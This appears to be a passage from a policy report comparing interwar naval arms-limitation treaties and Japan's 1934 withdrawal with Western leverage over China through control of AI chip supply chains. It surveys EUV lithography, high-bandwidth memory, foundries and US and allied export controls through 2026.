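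The American threat did not always work. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, which was meant to limit smaller warships, Admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese that the United States would use its "unlimited wealth" in an arms race if they refused the 10:10:6 ratio. The conference failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. But in 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, argued that Japan would lose a race. He accepted a treaty that gave Japan almost 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in the heavy cruisers that its admirals wanted most.

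### How Japan left and the others raised the limits

The Washington Treaty allowed its parties to leave. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations, and a party whose security had changed could call a conference to amend the terms. Any party could also end the treaty by giving two years' notice. Under Article XXIII, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so a country that left also freed its rivals from their limits.

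In December 1934 Japan decided to give notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings", with naval authorities sending the news by wireless to squadrons and bases. The ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, delivered the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. His letter, printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), simply invokes Article XXIII.

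In a second note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. It also denied any intention of enlarging its navy. Hull (1934) gave the American reply in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. He expressed regret but conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

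At the next naval conference, in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. That month, according to Navy General Board, Britain approved a plan to lay down ten battleships by 1940-41.

The treaty that Britain, the United States and France signed that March let any party exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it ordered a ship that was too large or too heavily armed. The party could go as far beyond the limits as it thought its security required, but it first had to tell the others what it planned and why, consult them, and wait three months. After that it could also alter ships already under construction. The text in the New Zealand parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) has a separate clause for other changes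 of circumstance, which let a party depart only from its announced building programme for the year. A party could not use this clause just because another party was building many ships within the limits.

The clauses turned out-building into a procedure. They let the remaining parties respond to Japan without giving up the limits among themselves.

| Date | Event | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
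| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice | The Washington Treaty will end in two years |
| 25 March 1936 | Britain, the United States and France sign the new treaty | 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns per ship, once in force |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington Treaty ends | No ceilings on total tonnage and no freeze on Pacific bases |
| 27 March 1937 | Japan declines the 14-inch limit | The gun limit in the new treaty returns to 16 inches |
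| July 1937 | The signatories finish ratifying the new treaty | Its limits take effect after a gap of about seven months |
| 12 February 1938 | Japan refuses to reveal its building plans | The parties begin to consider larger ships |
| 30 June 1938 | The three parties agree a new size limit | 45,000 tons per ship |

Raising a limit helped some parties more than others. Britain had laid down its first two *King George V* battleships in January 1937 and could not wait to learn what Japan would do about gun size, so it kept to 14 inches. The United States started its new battleships later that year and gave them 16-inch guns.

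The parties also raised the size limit in 1938 without knowing what Japan was building. They had only rumours and Japan's refusal to discuss its plans. *Yamato* had by then been under construction for more than seven months, and her displacement of over 60,000 tons exceeded the new limit by at least a third.

### Did the system collapse because denial was impossible?

Japan signed naval treaties in 1922 and 1930, although no country could deny it armour or heavy guns in either year. The same was true in 1934, so the inability to deny Japan these arms cannot explain on its own why the limits held for so long and then ended.

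Japan had also long objected to its ratio. Costlow writes that on the day Japan accepted the lower figure, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at Washington, wept and shouted that war with America had begun. For some years, officers who shared his view did not control policy. Katō Tomosaburō, who had supported the treaty, died in 1923. Hamaguchi needed the young emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty accepted. A gunman shot Hamaguchi later that year, and he died of his wounds in 1931. Over the next few years, Katō Kanji's allies drove treaty supporters out of the navy's influential posts.

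The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931 without its government's approval. The conquest made a quarrel with the United States more likely, so Japan's naval strength mattered more. Two days before Japan gave notice that it would end the naval treaty, the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, described a navy eager to match the army's deeds and keep its standing with the public (Grew, 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). He had also heard of repeated plots to kill members of the government, which probably discouraged ministers from defending an unpopular treaty.

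Grew also thought Japanese policy rested on a belief that the United States would never build up to its treaty limits. Maurer and Maurer likewise argue that Japan's naval leaders of the 1930s expected America's resources to matter little if its politicians lacked the will to use them. Such doubts seriously weakened the threat of out-building. Katō Tomosaburō had feared the same shipyards and steelworks in 1921, but at that time fifteen ships were already under construction.

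Faster American building might not have kept Japan in the treaty. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, Congress authorised more than a hundred warships. Japanese planners may not have believed that Congress would pay for them. Or they may have believed it and wanted to leave for that reason, because Japan's actual naval strength would fall towards 60 per cent of America's as the new ships entered service.

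Grew predicted that Japan would never invite a naval race. The army and navy already took about 47 per cent of a budget of some 2.2 billion yen, Manchuria was expensive, and large parts of the population needed relief. He expected Japan to seek a compromise once the United States had completed its building programme. He admitted that this was guesswork, and Japan began *Yamato* long before the programme was finished. Money may also have restrained governments less than it once had. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that governments in the 1920s expected cuts in arms spending to bring prosperity, whereas by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed to help economies recover.

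The huge American naval expansion of 1940 gave Japan a further reason to attack early instead of bringing it back to negotiation. Out-building a rival probably works best before a race starts, when the rival can still avoid the race by agreeing to limits.

Of these explanations, the shift of power inside the Japanese navy and the low opinion of American resolve seem to best explain the timing, because both had changed a good deal since 1922.

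### An armour embargo in 1934

If the United States, Britain, France and Italy had agreed in 1934 to refuse to sell armour plate, heavy guns and gun mountings to any party that left the treaty, Japan would have lost almost nothing, because it made all of these at home and bought almost none abroad. The Kure arsenal could still have laid down *Yamato* in November 1937.

A wider embargo on machine tools and nickel might have delayed the battleship Yamato. But Japan laid her keel almost three years after giving notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which was enough time to build up stocks or buy tools from Germany. The embargo would also have needed a legal power that the American president did not get until 1940.

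Suppose instead that Japan still depended on British firms for its largest warships, as it partly had when it ordered *Kongō*. The same embargo could have stopped new battleships for years. Japan might have stayed in the treaty until it had its own armour works, or it might have left anyway and spent the money on aircraft and submarines. In either case, Katō Kanji's allies would still have resented the ratio. The lack of a power to deny explains why nobody could stop Japan from leaving and building as it liked, but not, by itself, why Japan chose to leave.

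The best argument that denial could have mattered more is that it would have been cheap. Congress had to pay for battleships to out-build Japan, whereas refusing to sell Japan armour would have cost only some lost orders. In August 1935 an isolationist Congress banned arms sales to countries at war. It might have been willing to cut off a treaty-breaker's armour years before it would pay for a much larger fleet, so the lack of this option may have mattered most when the United States was least willing to build. However, the United States did supply oil that Japan badly needed, and it kept selling it until 1941.

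## Which stages of chip production one bloc controls

Japan could make every finished part of a battleship. China designs AI chips and makes some of them, but at several stages it relies on foreign suppliers or much worse domestic substitutes. Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade site, puts China's share of the world's wafer fabrication at 24 per cent and of chip assembly and testing at 30 per cent, but its share of chip design at only 6 per cent and of design software and licensed design blocks at 3 per cent. These figures cover every kind of chip, including the simple ones in washing machines, so the fabrication and assembly shares probably overstate China's position in AI chips.

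Western control of each stage of chipmaking needs separate evidence, though descriptions of a Western chokepoint often merge the stages. ASML makes all the world's EUV machines, so it could end the supply by itself. Three companies in two allied countries make almost all high-bandwidth memory, so a refusal works only if all three take part. Nvidia has the largest share of processor design but faces real competitors, and a customer could try one of them if Nvidia alone refused to sell.

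### Processor design and design software

Nvidia's chips provided 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chip companies shipped from April to June 2026, and Google's provided 25.4 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Most designers do not publish exact numbers, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. It warns that its estimates are often very uncertain.

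Nvidia's share looks smaller when measured by number of chips. UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, a Taiwanese news report, cites a forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES that Nvidia will ship 33.1 per cent of the world's AI processors in 2027, while custom chips such as Google's will make up about 60 per cent. Part of the gap exists because Nvidia is expected to lose business to Google and Amazon, and part probably exists because each Nvidia chip is more powerful.

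Nvidia's exact share matters less for denying chips to China than the nationality of its competitors. Google, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom are also American, so the US government can stop all of them from selling to China without asking an ally.

China needs less foreign help in design than at most other stages. Huawei and Cambricon both design AI processors, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese designs to take most of the home market. Customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best products have to buy something else, so a large home share does not prove that the chips are good. But it suggests that China's main difficulty is getting its designs made. Most American designers also need outside manufacturers, usually TSMC in Taiwan.

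Engineers mostly lay out chips with software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, or from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that grew out of an American company. These three had roughly three-quarters of world sales of this software in 2024. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* includes an older estimate that firms in the United States and allied countries had 95 per cent of the core IP market, including 43 per cent for Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner.

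Huawei is trying to replace American chip design software with its own. The Washington think tank CSIS expects this to be harder than replacing Google's Android on its phones after 2019, when Huawei could build on open-source code. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, design software needs new methods for arranging circuits, complex simulations, and models of the manufacturing process that rest on decades of experience.

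The Emerging Technology Observatory points out that software is also easier to copy and move than a machine. A Chinese designer with an old copy, licensed or pirated, can keep using it, but without updates for newer manufacturing processes. Chinese factories cannot run the newest processes anyway, so old versions may be good enough for some time. The United States stopped sales of design software to China in mid-2025 but allowed them again after about five weeks, too soon to show how long Chinese designers could have managed.

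### How EUV lithography works

A lithography machine can print finer lines if it uses light of a shorter wavelength or optics that gather light from a wider angle. Engineers express this as

w = k × λ / NA

Here w is the width of the narrowest line in a regular pattern of lines and spaces, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the angle over which the optics gather light. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

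The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water to raise NA to 1.35. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. If k is 0.3 for both, the older machine can print lines about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine lines about 12 nanometres wide. (Process names such as "7 nanometre" and "2 nanometre" no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature.)

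ASML's light source makes EUV light from molten tin because no ordinary lamp gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres. It fires about 50,000 droplets of tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each thinner than a human hair. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off the EUV light.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors. Air absorbs it too, so the light's whole path must be in a vacuum. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 per cent is left. According to CSIS, less than 1 per cent of the source's energy reaches the wafer. The source must therefore be extremely powerful, and the mirrors so smooth that their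 bumps are smaller than an atom.

ASML relies on other specialists for much of its EUV lithography machine. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the laser, both in Germany, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego. These companies have specialist suppliers of their own. To copy the machine, a country would have to reproduce much of this network and then make the parts work together thousands of times an hour, without the mirrors drifting or tin fouling them.

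By the 1920s every established armour-maker knew the Krupp method, and a US Navy manual described it step by step. EUV lithography went into mass production only around 2019, after more than twenty years of development. Most people who know how to make it work are employees of ASML or its suppliers, and stolen drawings would leave out much of what they know.

EUV machines cost more than 150 million dollars each and take 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy. Owners still depend on ASML after buying one. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, describes machines the size of a school bus that need constant maintenance from ASML's engineers. ASML also says that it can detect when any machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help.

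According to a company document reported by Bloomberg, ASML's count for 2026 was 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. ASML prepared the document to answer American suspicions that a machine had reached China, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its engineers maintain the machines, so it should know where they are.

China may not need to copy ASML's design exactly. Huawei reportedly has a prototype that makes its light from tin droplets, as ASML's machines do, and CSIS mentions research on producing EUV light from a beam of electrons instead. Experts have sometimes misjudged this industry. In the 1980s IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because optical lithography seemed close to its limit, but engineers kept improving optical methods for decades. Even with a new light source, China would still need the mirrors and the rest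 of the machine.

### Older lithography machines

ASML also leads in DUV machines, but here it has competitors. In Japan, Nikon makes machines of the same advanced type and Canon makes simpler ones. China's SMEE also makes simpler machines and has been trying for years to match the advanced type.

Multi-patterning lets a factory use a DUV machine to print finer lines than the formula allows for one exposure. The factory splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used this method to reach 7-nanometre production in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible.

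The method is expensive. A layer that takes four exposures needs four times as much lithography work as a layer that takes one, plus extra etching, and each extra step can spoil the chip. If each exposure ruined 1 per cent of the chips (an invented figure), ten layers with one exposure each would leave about 90 per cent of them good, while ten layers with four exposures each would leave about 67 per cent.

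After the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, Chinese manufacturers bought DUV machines instead. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. It also quotes FDD Action, an American advocacy group, calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

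That seems too strong for 2026, because China would keep the machines it already has. If the bloc also withheld spare parts, software updates and engineers' visits, those machines would gradually become less reliable, though Chinese engineers might keep some running with home-made parts. Critics of such a ban also warn, IO+ reports, that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them.

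### Other process tools and materials

Between exposures, other machines coat the wafer, etch it, add new films and check for defects. The main makers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography, and KLA has most of the market for several kinds of inspection. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) and much of its silicon wafer supply.

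Deloitte expected etching, design software and the tools for making a newer kind of transistor to become further chokepoints by 2026. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. Deloitte predicted that trade barriers would affect at least $30 billion of critical technologies that year, including EUV equipment and tools for packaging high-bandwidth memory. It expected the AI chips that depend on these technologies to be worth about $300 billion.

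China has made more progress with these tools than with lithography. Naura sells many kinds of equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, and TSMC has used etching machines from another Chinese firm, AMEC. China still has trouble making the most precise inspection machines and the purest chemicals, so the bloc's leverage varies by tool. China has the leverage over some minerals because it dominates the refining of gallium and several rare earths, and it has restricted exports of both.

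### Advanced fabrication

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 per cent and SMIC 5.4 per cent.

These shares cover every kind of chip made under contract, so SMIC looks almost equal to Samsung even though Samsung also sells production at much smaller feature sizes. TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth to computer parts, memory and the simpler chips that surround an AI processor. The shares also exclude the chips Intel makes for its own products. MacroPolo's older estimate that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the most advanced chips is probably a better guide to the stage that matters here.

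TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that two of TSMC's competitors, Intel and Samsung, brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But those were processors for laptops and phones. TSMC still makes the AI chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's American competitors, and its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter. If TSMC refused a customer, Samsung or Intel could take the order only if it had spare capacity and the customer had time to redesign the chip for a different process.

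SMIC's best process is in the 7-nanometre class or, by some reports, slightly better. SMIC can already make useful AI processors with it, but without EUV machines each one costs more and more of them are defective.

Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast. In 1941 Japan responded to an oil embargo by seizing oilfields. China would have less to gain from seizing a chip factory, because the factory would still need spare parts and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

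### High-bandwidth memory

In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50 per cent of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung, also of South Korea, took 33 per cent, and Micron of the United States took 18 per cent, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent. Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, so one maker willing to sell could probably supply a good part of what the others refused to sell.

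China's best hope is CXMT, already the fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. Reuters reported in October 2026 that it planned limited production of HBM3E, the type that brought in most of the industry's high-bandwidth memory revenue that year. The report, which The Standard published as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, cites two unnamed people who said 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips were usable. SK hynix's share is around 70 per cent, so CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of usable ones. One of the sources also said that CXMT's product performed in tests more like SK hynix's previous generation of memory.

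In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships memory of its own design but does not say who makes it. Some foreign memory also reaches China, since the stacks are small and easy to hide. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers have looked for it in unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

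CXMT was making large profits from ordinary memory in 2026 and building new factories. Those profits and a guaranteed customer in the Chinese AI industry should help it improve. But it has no EUV machines, which the three established makers use for some of their newest memory.

### Packaging

TSMC leads in the dense packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. The largest specialist packaging firms are ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. MacroPolo puts China's share of packaging and testing at about 25 per cent and the United States' share at 20 per cent. Evertiq puts China's share at 30 per cent, which would make it the country with the largest share.

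Most of that work is ordinary packaging, which is much easier than joining a processor to several stacks of memory. Even so, China's packaging firms are experienced, and China lacks fewer tools at this stage than at any earlier one. Refusing to package chips for Chinese customers might cause them trouble for a year or two but would be unlikely to stop them.

### Denial leverage at each stage

The table shows whether each stage meets the conditions for denial leverage, with China as the rival and the United States and its allies as the bloc. It assumes that every government in the bloc agrees to refuse to supply China.

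| Stage | Suppliers in the bloc | Smuggling and stocks | China's best domestic alternative | Denial leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Several, led by Nvidia | Finished chips are easy to hide | Huawei and Cambricon | Strong over the best finished chips, weak over China's ability to design its own |
| Design software | Three main firms | Old copies keep working | Empyrean, with an incomplete set of tools | Moderate |
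| EUV lithography | ASML only | Very hard to move or run in secret | A reported prototype | Very strong |
| Older lithography | ASML and Nikon for the advanced type | Over 300 machines already in China | SMEE, with simpler machines | Strong over growth, weaker over present output |
| Other tools and materials | A few firms for each tool | Installed machines last for years | Naura and AMEC | Strong for some tools, weak for others |
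| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | A front company could place an order | SMIC, at about 7 nanometres | Strong |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Small and easy to hide | CXMT, with low yields | Strong in 2026, likely to shrink |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE and Amkor | Makes little difference | JCET | Weak |

China's domestic production of processors and memory would probably grow much faster if SMIC and CXMT could buy EUV machines. ASML's position therefore helps the bloc keep its leverage in fabrication and memory, even though refusing to sell them the machines does not reduce what Chinese factories already produce.

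It is uncertain how long this control will last. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that China is putting nearly $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks there is less and less time in which manufacturing will be concentrated enough to support controls built into the chips. The table suggests this period may end earlier for memory than for lithography.

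### Which governments decide

The United States controls processor design almost alone and is strong in design software and several process tools, but it does not make EUV machines. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and it stopped the 2019 sale under heavy American pressure. Japan has controlled exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers in 2025, and South Korean companies need their government's approval to transfer certain chip technologies abroad.

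The United States can nevertheless restrict some goods made abroad. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule requires an American licence to send certain such goods, made with American technology, software or equipment, to countries or customers that the rule names.

High-bandwidth memory that SK hynix makes in South Korea may contain no American parts, but the factory almost certainly uses American machines to etch and inspect its wafers. Since December 2024, the US export rule on products made with such machines has covered this kind of memory when it is bound for China. SK hynix therefore needs American permission to ship it to a company in Shenzhen, whatever South Korean law allows.

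Under another rule, American controls normally apply to a foreign product bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A 100-million-dollar machine would need a licence if it had a 30-million-dollar American light source, but not if the source were worth 20 million. In 2023 the United States cut this threshold to zero for some DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so that any controlled American part was enough. The change did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself.

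The United States can fine a foreign company that ignores these rules, or cut it off from American suppliers. Few chipmakers could survive losing those suppliers. In 2020 the United States extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC then stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, although Taiwan had not banned the trade.

The United States has been more cautious with the Netherlands and Japan. When it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from both countries and about thirty others, but not from Taiwan or South Korea. It has relied on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two DUV models that the American rule had covered, and ASML has since applied to it for permission to export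 them.

This caution comes partly from mutual dependence. The United States could threaten to withhold the San Diego light sources from ASML, but without them ASML could not supply TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and American companies would soon run short of chips. ASML also employs the engineers who service the machines in China, and the United States would find it hard to stop their visits against their own government's wishes. Jacobs reports that the Trump administration has ways to halt support for restricted Chinese firms outright but has not used them.

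The allies also bear unequal costs. Jacobs reports that a ban on DUV sales to China would hit business that ASML expected to provide about a fifth of its 2026 revenue. IO+ reports criticism that American firms keep getting exemptions. For example, the US government let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. China has also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Dutch government had formally rejected a proposed American law on allied controls, citing its sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML.

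Some allies are also uneasy about depending on the United States. Egan writes that close partners have begun asking for AI computing capacity from non-American suppliers. Maremonti (2026), in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, calls for the European Union and Taiwan to pursue autonomy in design software, which would weaken American control of that stage.

The United States could not make AI chips at close to today's volume without Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Any of the three governments could in principle refuse to supply it, but all of them rely on American protection and would have much to lose.

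## How far refusing chips and tools has held China back

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips since 2022. By late 2026 China had fewer and weaker AI chips than the United States, and its leading chip manufacturer was reportedly getting only about half the usual share of working chips from its advanced wafers. Chinese companies could still train models only months behind the best American ones. Refusing machines has probably held China back more than refusing chips, because the United States never stopped selling China some chips and kept changing which ones it allowed.

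### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The United States relied on persuasion for the first refusal. A Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but it contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale under its own rules, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Then Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

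| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands stops the first EUV sale to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts the best AI chips and many tools for making advanced chips |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands starts to control the better DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States lowers the chip limits and requires licences for 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking tool |
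| April 2025 | The United States stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| August 2025 | It allows them again |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 |
| August 2026 | The first H200s arrive under Chinese import licences |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts the renting of AI chips abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, and after the 2023 rules covered those too, it designed the weaker H20. The 2025 reversal on the H20 was reportedly part of a bargain in which China relaxed its controls on minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

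Under the H200 policy, Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 AI chips overall. Tencent could buy 150,000, according to congressional data reported in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000.

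Few of these chips reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government kept them out. In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). When China began to license imports, it made each company keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

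The proposed MATCH Act would deny China more chipmaking machines. It covers every immersion DUV machine, the advanced type that prints through water, and singles out factories linked to SMIC, Huawei and the large Chinese memory makers. American officials would first ask allies to adopt matching rules. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that ally's companies. The deadline is 240 days in the House text and 150 days in the Senate's, with one possible extension of 90 days.

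Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the bill won the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to be attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the package. Negotiators had softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from servicing them. Two companion bills would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and require a way to track exported chips.

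### China's computing power and its models

CSIS used sales data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to project how many AI processors each country would have at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has instead listed known AI supercomputers, and has also measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Congress an estimate of Huawei's output.

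| Measure | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors, end of 2025 (CSIS) | United States 14.3 million, China 4.6 million | Counts weak and strong chips alike, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones |
| Share of AI supercomputer performance, 2025 (Epoch AI) | United States about 75%, China about 15% | Covers only a fraction of the world's installations |
| Huawei's AI chips per year | 200,000 at most (Kessler) to about 950,000 (implied by CSIS) | The estimates differ almost fivefold |
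| Lag of the best Chinese model, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Depends on which tests go into the comparison |

Nearly 60 per cent of China's processors in the CSIS count were chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so China had bought most of its AI processors legally from an American company. The projection may be somewhat high, because it assumed that deliveries would continue, but the United States blocked the H20 for part of 2025.

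The chips that the United States did sell were much weaker. US export rules score each chip by how much calculation it can do. An H200 scores about 16,000 and an H20 about 2,400, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could do roughly twice as much calculation as the 1.9 million H20s and similar chips that CSIS expected China to have. The gap is smaller for running a finished model than for training one, because the H20 has fast memory. China's decision to leave the H200s in Hong Kong suggests that its government cares a great deal about giving Chinese chip designers a market.

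CSIS argues that the number of chips one company can bring together matters more than the national total. The largest American training runs at the time of its paper used about 100,000 processors, about 2 per cent of China's total. CSIS concludes that China could match this scale, and perhaps build clusters of several hundred thousand, by concentrating its chips in a few places. But it expects a single leading model to need millions of processors by 2030, when smuggled, weakened and home-made chips would no longer be enough. On this view, the refusal has had little effect on the best Chinese models so far but will have more later, if training runs keep growing and Chinese factories do not catch up first.

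The seven-month lag is consistent with this. Epoch AI measured it by combining many test results into one scale and finding how long after an American model a Chinese model reached the same score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with the best American ones, although DeepSeek had trained it on far fewer and weaker chips. It's hard to say how long the lag would be without the controls. Chinese developers can learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models, and American companies would probably have led for some time without them. A chip shortage may also have effects these tests don't measure, because a company can train an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for many customers.

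The chip shortage has raised Chinese companies' costs. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes one expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to train a model that an American company could train on 1,000 H100s. Linking so many chips uses more electricity and loses some of their computing power to communication between them. Chinese companies have been willing to pay, and some have written more efficient software as a result.

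### What the refusal of machines has cost

SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors on DUV machines because it cannot get EUV ones. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports industry estimates that about 40 per cent of the chips from this process work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At those rates, SMIC has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as another manufacturer gets from one. DUV also needs extra exposures, which make each wafer slower to process.

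SMIC has used these machines to reach the 5-nanometre class, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, but it may not get much further. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. If he is right, they can make more AI chips by building more factories, but each new generation of chips will improve less than rival American chips.

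As China bought DUV machines in place of EUV ones, its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, the count of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. The refusal has therefore limited the quality of Chinese chips more than their quantity.

Bans on finished chips and on chipmaking machines also work at different speeds. If the United States allowed unlimited chip sales tomorrow, a Chinese company with enough money could close much of its shortage within a year or two. SMIC would need considerably longer to install EUV machines and learn to make chips with them. The same delay makes a ban on machines slow to take effect, a disadvantage for a state that wants to respond to a breach within months.

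### How chips and computing power got through

Stockpiling was easiest when supplier countries imposed controls at different times. The United States announced its controls on chipmaking tools in October 2022, but the Dutch controls on DUV machines began eleven months later, and Chinese factories kept ordering in between. In late 2023 the Dutch government partly withdrew a licence for two models (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Chinese companies also ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024.

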